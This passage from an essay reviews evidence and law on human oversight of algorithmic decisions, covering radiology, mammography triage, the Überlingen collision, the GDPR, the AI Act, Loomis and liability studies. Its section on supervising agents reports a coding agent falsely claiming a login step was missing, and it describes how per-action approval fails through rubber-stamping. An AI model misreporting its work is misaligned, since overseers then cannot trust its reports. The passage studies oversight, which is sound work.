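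The other mistake is the double counting that Amin and colleagues described in theory. Radiologists treated the network's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the network gives this patient 30%. If the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the network usually gives 60% to X-rays with such a shadow, the 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate, even though it is above the 10% average. In 22.5% of the assessments, the advice seemed to favor changing the estimate in the opposite direction from the one it supported given what the radiologist already knew, and it made those assessments worse.

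The team then calculated the best way to allocate cases for one finding, cloudy areas in the lung. Their rule used the network's prediction to assign each case to the network alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the network's advice. Each reading by a radiologist cost $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the network should decide almost every case, because a reading must then prevent at least a tenth of a missed diagnosis to justify its cost. Few readings can do that, since an unassisted radiologist's average loss is only about 0.12 of a missed diagnosis per case. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the advice. Compared with having radiologists read every case, with or without advice, the most accurate allocation reduced the loss from wrong decisions and saved about $5 of reading time per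 case.

No hospital has tried this allocation. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the hard cases might read them differently, and those who read fewer ordinary X-rays might lose some skill. The network dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would take over more cases unless radiologists learned to use its advice better. About 48% of radiologists already improved with the 2019 network's advice, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to assisted radiologists if the rest stopped making the two mistakes.

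Pooled evidence also favours dividing the work. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new experiments appear, found more augmentation and more synergy when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Dividing the work is a broader category than deferral. It also found more augmentation when the AI gave explanations, which Vaccaro and colleagues had not found. Both results come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

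### Holding advice back

A milder change leaves every decision with the human but shows the advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants, who estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Each participant first made an unaided estimate. For one group, a second model, trained on other people's estimates, then determined whether they saw the risk model's prediction, which they did in 37% of cases. The score below is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

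| When participants saw the advice | Average score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Exactly when it was better than their own estimate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

People accepted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only some of the time, even if the timing was random. Most of the rise in acceptance came from showing advice less often. Good timing still mattered, since randomly timed advice produced a lower score than constant advice. The method in the last row requires knowing the outcome, so no real system could match it, but it beats the risk model's own score of about 0.80, which shows that synergy was possible.

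Selective advice beat constant advice by only 0.011 on this scale, but it changed the kind of error people made. With selective advice, people wrongly flagged 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38.0% with constant advice. They failed to flag 51.4% of those who broke their terms, compared with 41.8%. A court would have to decide whether it would accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongly flagged defendants.

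McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, also design the advice around the person who receives it. They assume that a recommendation can only move someone towards the recommended choice. The result then depends on what the person would choose without a recommendation and whether they comply with one. A recommendation to reject an applicant whom the manager would reject anyway has no effect, but one that moves the manager away from a good choice does harm, even if the algorithm is right more often than the manager overall. The designer should therefore train the algorithm on the manager's mistakes as well as on the applicants' results.

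In an online experiment, people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with one of several recommendation algorithms. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. People who used it did better than both unassisted people and any of the algorithms alone.

This approach can make advice misleading in a way that accuracy figures don't show. If managers give advice too little weight, a designer could improve their decisions by exaggerating it, but "hire" would then no longer mean that the model predicts the applicant will do well. Noti and Chen avoid this by keeping the two models separate, so that one estimates risk without exaggeration and the other only determines when to show advice. An interpretable model also offers some protection, because a manager who can redo the sum will notice an exaggerated result.

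### One reader, two readers or none

The largest trials of dividing work between AI and radiologists are in breast screening. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, though very few of the women screened have cancer. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI assigned each scan to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites the trial's earlier results, in which the AI system reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and 29% more cancers were detected.

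Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports interval cancers in its final results. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The plausible range for the difference with AI runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the 20% increase that the team had agreed in advance to tolerate. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

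A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI to decide where human attention should go, but not letting AI decide alone. The trial also can't separate the benefit of having AI sort the scans from the benefit of having it mark them.

Germany's PRAIM study shows more clearly what the human readers add. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. When a radiologist judged a scan clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert pointed to the area and prompted a second look. Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

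Recalls prompted by the software's alerts found cancer far more often than recalls of women whose scans it had tagged as normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, more than one for every three recalls. They also recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if the software had cleared those scans by itself, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5%.

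On these figures, having humans read the "normal" scans prevented about one missed cancer per 13,000 women, but it also led to many false alarms and used most of the reading time that automation could save. Whether that is worth it depends as much on values as on accuracy. The estimate leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. PRAIM was also not a randomised trial, because radiologists chose when to use the software, and they tended to use it on easier scans. The team corrected for this statistically, but some of its members work for Vara, which makes the software.

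In a Spanish trial, software cleared low-risk scans with no human reader. Each of the 31,301 women had her scans assessed both this way and by standard double reading, and the new strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, according to the summary on cancer.fr. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the new strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but missed 24 that double reading found. Of those 24, the software had cleared 11 with no human reader, and radiologists had read the other 13 with AI support and missed them. The new strategy's disadvantage was about 14% more recalls, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

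*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that research up to 2025 supports AI as a second reader, not a replacement for radiologists. MASAI's final results came later but don't overturn it, because MASAI kept a reader for every scan. The Spanish trial weakens the conclusion for low-risk scans. England began a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

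All these systems are opaque. When software clears a scan that no radiologist reads, the woman's safety depends on the software's measured error rates and on someone continuing to measure them.

### Obeying the machine over Überlingen

A pilot on a collision course has only seconds to act, whereas a radiologist can set a difficult scan aside for a colleague. Airliners therefore carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres and issue instructions, which pilots call resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend, though each crew still flies its own aircraft.

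On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, a controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advice to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

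The investigators attributed this only partly to the Tupolev's crew. They also found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew had no clear rule about whether the controller or TCAS took priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as a main defence against collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

The European Union's rules of the air, which follow the international standard, now clearly require pilots to respond to a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. These rules resemble the default that Grove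 and Meehl suggested for clinicians.

Aviation has stronger reasons for such a rule than medicine does. The override formula assumes that a mistaken override spoils only one decision. With TCAS, one crew's override can also make it fatal for the other crew to comply, because the two systems choose manoeuvres that are meant to be flown together. At Überlingen, TCAS also had more recent information than the controller, who did not know what it had advised. And the task is narrow enough for engineers to test the system on a vast number of simulated encounters. Überlingen shows that a safety-critical field can keep a human at the controls and still remove nearly all of the human's discretion, but it doesn't show that judges should obey a bail recommendation, which has none of these features.

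Explanations can do little to help at this speed. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested them in a fast computer game in which a person and a software agent pass objects to each other. Players who received no explanations did somewhat better than those who did, though chance would produce a gap that large about 14% of the time. Players given spoken explanations improved 2.4 times as fast as those given none, but ended up no better. The experiment was small, and its explanations described what the agent was doing, not where it tends to fail.

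Knowing a system's weaknesses is probably more useful, and people can learn them before an emergency. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* reports that general descriptions of how a system behaves help people rely on it more selectively. Pilots similarly learn in training that a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority over TCAS, so they don't have to work out during an emergency whether to follow TCAS.

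In slower tasks, control can pass back and forth. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes that most deferral rules assign a case once, while in a longer task the value of involving a human changes from moment to moment. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models the human as taking over when the expected advantage of human control exceeds a threshold inversely proportional to the human's readiness to intervene. If tiredness or trust halves that readiness, the advantage has to be twice as large before the person acts. Supervision is therefore weakest when the operator has had nothing to do for hours. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) likewise warns that people who only monitor automated vehicles lose track of the situation.

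### Approving a stream of actions

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and running software, are hard to supervise because they take so many actions. A human can stay in charge if the agent asks permission before every action. Suppose an agent makes 600 requests a day and 1% of them are harmful. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes five hours, and 594 of them need no intervention. Dell'Acqua's theory predicts that people will stop checking when errors are this rare, and in practice they come to approve requests without thinking. Even in PRAIM, where a miss could be fatal, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. The scans tagged as normal may have been easier to read, so the faster reading was not necessarily careless.

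Reviewing requests one at a time also hides the errors that matter. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent first tried to read a file from the wrong location and visibly failed. Later the agent reported that a login step was missing, although it had already inspected the code that contained the step. A false belief like that can make a series of later requests look reasonable. The supervisor has to decide whether to take over, check the agent's claims more closely for a while or let it continue, and an "approve" button doesn't offer those choices.

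Better displays help people notice trouble, but that may not be enough for them to intervene successfully. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool for people who supervise several coding agents at once. Its users became better at spotting signs that an agent needed help, but their interventions did not become significantly more successful. Some said the tool had taken over the record-keeping that used to make them feel in control. When asked which version made the agents' work easier to verify, nine of 16 users saw no difference.

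*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended on how someone had set the agent up rather than on which model it ran. Users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, but few products offered them. Deferral could provide one such control. If only 20 of the 600 daily actions are impossible to undo, the agent can carry out and record the rest, and a person can spend five minutes on each of the 20, or 100 minutes in total. That leaves time to review a random sample of the other 580, which is the only way to find out whether the rule is letting harmful actions through.

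## Laws that require a human to decide

Some laws limit which of these arrangements institutions can choose by requiring a human to take part in important decisions about people. These laws differ on whether the human must make the final decision and whether the human must be able to understand the model's advice.

| Rule | Must a human decide? | Must that human understand the advice? |
|---|---|---|
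| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions, with three exceptions | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, but a human must be able to override the system | Enough to interpret its output and know its limits |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Mainly when the decision uses sensitive data | Yes, under the regulator's draft guidance |
| US exemption for clinical software | Yes, as a condition of the exemption | Yes, well enough to review the basis of the advice |
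| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | Yes | No |

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

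Because of the word "solely", an organisation could easily avoid the rule by paying someone to approve whatever the model recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed a similar loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

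The CJEU rejected that defence. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is insufficient. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise applicants would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA, having made no decision, would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender, which might have that duty, would generally not know how the score was calculated.

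This test depends on how people use a score, not on who formally has the last word. But the CJEU did not set a figure for how often lenders must follow a score before the score counts as the decision, and agreement alone is a poor guide to how strongly they draw on it. In Dane County, the court official's decisions usually matched the PSA's recommendation even when the official had not seen it. To measure how strongly staff draw on a score, an organisation would have to compare their decisions with and without it, as the Dane County trial did.

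The ruling can also conflict with accuracy. If bank staff know nothing relevant that the score leaves out, they may decide most accurately by following it every time, but then the score determines the decision. Telling staff to disagree more often would make the process look more human but the decisions less accurate. It is more sensible to treat the process as automated and give applicants the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

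The ruling's reach is less clear when a hospital or agency runs its own model. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties, and the missing explanation is less of a problem when one organisation both calculates the score and acts on it.

### What the affected person can find out

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person who faces an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

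According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

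A company that uses a short points score can easily meet this duty by listing the facts that lost the customer points, since that list is the whole calculation. The duty is harder to meet with a large additive model. Even if all 2,000 of its components can be inspected, a customer who received them would be no better off than one who received an algorithm.

The ruling doesn't ban opaque models either. The operator could tell a customer "With one fewer unpaid bill you would have got the contract", and this can be exactly true even when the model is a neural network. But the words "actually applied" should rule out some post hoc explanations. A simple formula that imitates a network's outputs but calculates them differently, as ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS may have done, does not describe the procedure the company applied.

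The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that count as automated under Article 22. If a bank employee with real discretion consults a black-box model and refuses a loan, the applicant may have a weaker right to an explanation than if the refusal had been fully automated. In effect, the law treats the employee's involvement as a substitute for the explanation, although the employee may understand the model's score no better than the applicant.

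### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk list includes many systems that score borrowers, rank job applicants or help decide who receives welfare benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

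- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a human to make the final decision, so a system could act by itself while someone watches and intervenes when necessary. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

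Under Article 14, the overseer mainly has to understand the system as a whole. A radiologist who knows that a network makes more mistakes with a new scanner understands one of its limitations, even if they can't tell why it rated a particular patient's scan as it did. The article mentions interpretation tools as one way to help people read the output, so a developer can offer a post hoc explanation. The Act therefore permits an opaque model if its human overseer has been equipped to do the job.

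Knowing about automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Qazi's physicians had trained in judging AI output critically, but their diagnoses were still worse when the advice was flawed. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody has spelled out how companies should comply or who the overseer should be.

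Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. McClune gives December 2027 as the date by which most companies must comply.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of the gap in the GDPR. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a human makes the decision. A person who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a bank might have to disclose that a low score and two missed payments counted heavily against an applicant, but it would not necessarily have to explain how the model reached the score.

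The starting date of Article 86 is less certain. It was also originally set for 2 August 2026, but Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 14, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying only the chapter on high-risk systems. On that basis, the right already exists. However, the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in the delayed chapter, so people may find the right hard to use before December 2027.

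### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In February 2026 it replaced Article 22 of the UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with Articles 22A to 22D. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new ones generally allow them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

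The restrictions remain tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A program that prescribed anticoagulants from patients' records with no clinician involved would need the patients' explicit consent. Without consent, it would need both a substantial public interest and either a contract that made the decision necessary or a law that required or authorised the decision.

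Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes what makes human involvement in a decision meaningful (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the outcome, and have enough training to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The review must happen in every case and before the decision takes effect. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an automated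 clock flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. A bank that sets credit limits automatically and reviews only the cases in which customers complain does not meet the standard.

A person can be present and still fail this test. *De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) recounts how an airline's algorithm oversold a flight that the labour law scholar Antonio Aloisi was booked on. The gate staff had two seats to give out, and they gave them to the first two people on the waiting list without considering anyone's circumstances. They could talk to the passengers but could decide almost nothing.

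The ICO's requirement that a human review every case also affects deferral. If software clears low-risk scans and radiologists read the rest, the cleared cases have no meaningful human involvement. Checking a random sample of the cleared scans helps the hospital measure the software's errors, but patients outside the sample still get no human review.

The requirement to understand the system's logic could strongly favour interpretable models. If it meant following the whole calculation, nobody could be meaningfully involved in a decision based on a neural network's advice. The ICO warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the outcome. But the draft doesn't forbid such profiling, and on a more lenient reading, general training in what the system uses and where it fails would be enough. The Colorado social workers had roughly that kind of knowledge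 of their score.

A readable model isn't exempt from the rules just because people wrote it. The ICO excludes cases in which software only applies a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. That exclusion seems unlikely to cover a risk score, even a points score with a fixed threshold, because the score evaluates a person, which the ICO treats as the mark of a decision.

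Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the same test in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, reports that the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view.

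This kind of independence is hard to arrange. Even judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. The committee also called for a dedicated AI law and prior approval for high-risk uses. These remain recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

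### The American exemption for clinical software

American medical law connects interpretability and the human's final decision more directly. Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its maker may then have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

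1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from devices that record signals.
2. It displays or analyses information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

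The two stroke models show how the conditions work. A program that calculates CHA2DS2-VA uses facts from the patient's chart, advises a clinician and can display every point in the score. The network tested in Kerala reads an ECG, which is a recorded signal, so it fails the conditions whether or not anyone can explain it. Independent review matters more for a neural network that predicts stroke from chart facts alone, because the clinician can see its inputs but not how it combined them.

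The FDA issued guidance in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe the software's logic and methods in plain language, along with the data behind them and the results of clinical testing, so that clinicians can review its recommendations independently. Clinicians should also learn which patient data the software used and whether any were missing. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician has no time to review the recommendation. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software merely because it offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

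The guidance does not require the clinician to be able to repeat the calculation. A developer could argue that a plain-language description of a network's design, training data and test results is enough. It is hard to see how a clinician could use that description to review the basis of a recommendation, as the statute requires, because it would show how well the network works on average but not why it put this patient's risk at 5%.

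A model that fails the test is still legal, but its maker loses the exemption and must follow the rules for devices. The law thus lets a clinician's ability to check the advice replace some of the regulator's scrutiny, but having the final say is not enough. This law treats the second question more carefully than the GDPR does, since under the GDPR a human with real discretion can remove the duty to explain.

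The exemption still depends on what clinicians are able to do and what the maker intends, not on whether clinicians check. In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights did not help people correct its worst mistake. The exemption alone therefore does not assure a hospital buying the software that its staff will catch errors.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose formula is a trade secret. The scores indicated a high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that nobody could challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the company had calculated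 it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence although the judge had considered a risk score from a tool called COMPAS. It did so because Loomis could check the facts behind the score against public records and his own interview answers, and because the judge had named other reasons for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who uses a score must explain which other factors support the sentence. Sentencing reports that contain a score must also warn the judge that the company behind COMPAS keeps the weights secret and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders.

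Here the judge's final decision justifies using a model that nobody in the courtroom can inspect. The court's reasoning works for wrong inputs, which a defendant can spot, but not for wrong weights. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

The requirement to give other reasons is also weaker than it looks, because most defendants facing prison have a criminal record or a serious charge that a judge can cite, whether or not the score influenced the sentence. The warnings advise caution but don't identify which scores judges should doubt. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, although it remains the best-known American decision on the subject.

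### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. All three assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people can't do this reliably. Adding explanations or training does not dependably solve the problem.

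Green's other objection is that these policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency may have a risk score that is too inaccurate or biased to be used without human oversight. If the law allows the score as long as an official makes the final decision, the agency can adopt it by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. Attention then moves away from whether the agency should use the tool at all. *Loomis* fits this description because the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS and treated a cautious judge as the remedy.

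Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency must justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works before adopting it. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

For a yes-or-no decision, an agency could gather such evidence by giving its staff 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and recording which recommendations they reject. If they override 100, then by the override formula the overrides raise accuracy only if more than 50 are right. The agency should look for about 60, because a result slightly above 50 could easily be luck. It could also plant errors among the cases, as Neely suggests. Bail would need a more complicated test because of the selective labels problem.

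### Replies to Green

One reply is that there are reasons to involve a human besides catching errors. Crick cites *Humans in the Loop* (2023), in which Rebecca Crootof and colleagues note that a person may also be there to justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow the process down. An official who misses most of the model's errors might still give an applicant a fair hearing. This is a good reason not to judge every reviewer by accuracy, but much of Green's complaint still holds. A court that defends a doubtful score by saying that judges will correct it should have evidence that they can.

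Others think the rules focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. Johann Laux, whose work Crick also summarises, puts more weight on the institution, including the reviewer's incentives and access to information. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that human oversight is unreliable but argues that its quality depends largely on relationships among people, which Article 14 leaves out. Professionals learn by consulting colleagues, and a precise-looking risk score may make them feel less need to ask. They also need contact with developers, who can fix faults that users keep noticing, and with the people affected by their decisions.

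The field studies offer some support for Banks's argument. The Colorado social workers, who seem to have used their score well, decided in teams, while the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided alone. But the two groups also differed in how much they knew beyond the model's inputs, and no study has compared teams with individuals using the same tool. The argument suggests a form of oversight that may be better, but an agency would still have to test it.

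Green's proposal has its own drawback. Unaided officials also make mistakes, and those mistakes will continue if an agency has to prove that oversight works before it introduces a useful tool. The evidence that Colorado's score reduced harm to children came from a randomised trial, so a law based on Green's idea would have to allow such trials before full approval. It would also have to make agencies wait for the results, which Dane County did not do.

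## Who is blamed, and what affected people accept

A human who misses most of a model's errors might still be worth keeping so that someone can be held responsible. This argument works only if the people who could have prevented the harm are blamed for it, and if the person who decided can give true reasons for the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, while designers and managers escape attention. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the person protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

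One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, but the managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. While trying to clear the pipe, two maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The automatic controls shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Replacement water could not get in because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

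The operators had no direct reading of the water level either, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Newspaper headlines blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still stated that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects that they were acting on false information in a control room they had not designed, at a plant where others had cut corners on maintenance.

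Famous accidents can show that blame sometimes falls this way, but not how often. The case does suggest asking whether any human who makes the final decision meets the two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral responsibility. As Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Don't blame me*, the person's actions must have contributed to the harm, and the person must have understood the situation well enough. The operators met the first condition but hardly met the second. A clinician who can reject a neural network's estimate but can't tell what it is based on may be in much the same position.

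### What mock jurors punish

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented malpractice cases against physicians. In one of the two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI system had also missed the bleeding, 50% did. When the AI had found it, nearly 75% did.

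Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed and participants learned how often the AI's all-clear is wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. If a hospital measures its software's errors, its physicians may therefore also be able to use the results in their defence.

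The order of work also affects blame. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports on a second experiment by some of the same researchers, again about a radiologist who missed something the AI had flagged. According to AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) found against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient suffered the same harm in both cases.

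A second reading could make the radiologist look more careful without making the diagnosis more accurate. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged first did no better. The jury study didn't test whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI also misses the problem.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied treatment instead of diagnosis. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read about a physician treating a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as large, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

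Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings from both studies are easiest to compare by the treatment that the patient received:

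| Dose given | AI advice | US public, 2020 | US public, repeat | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
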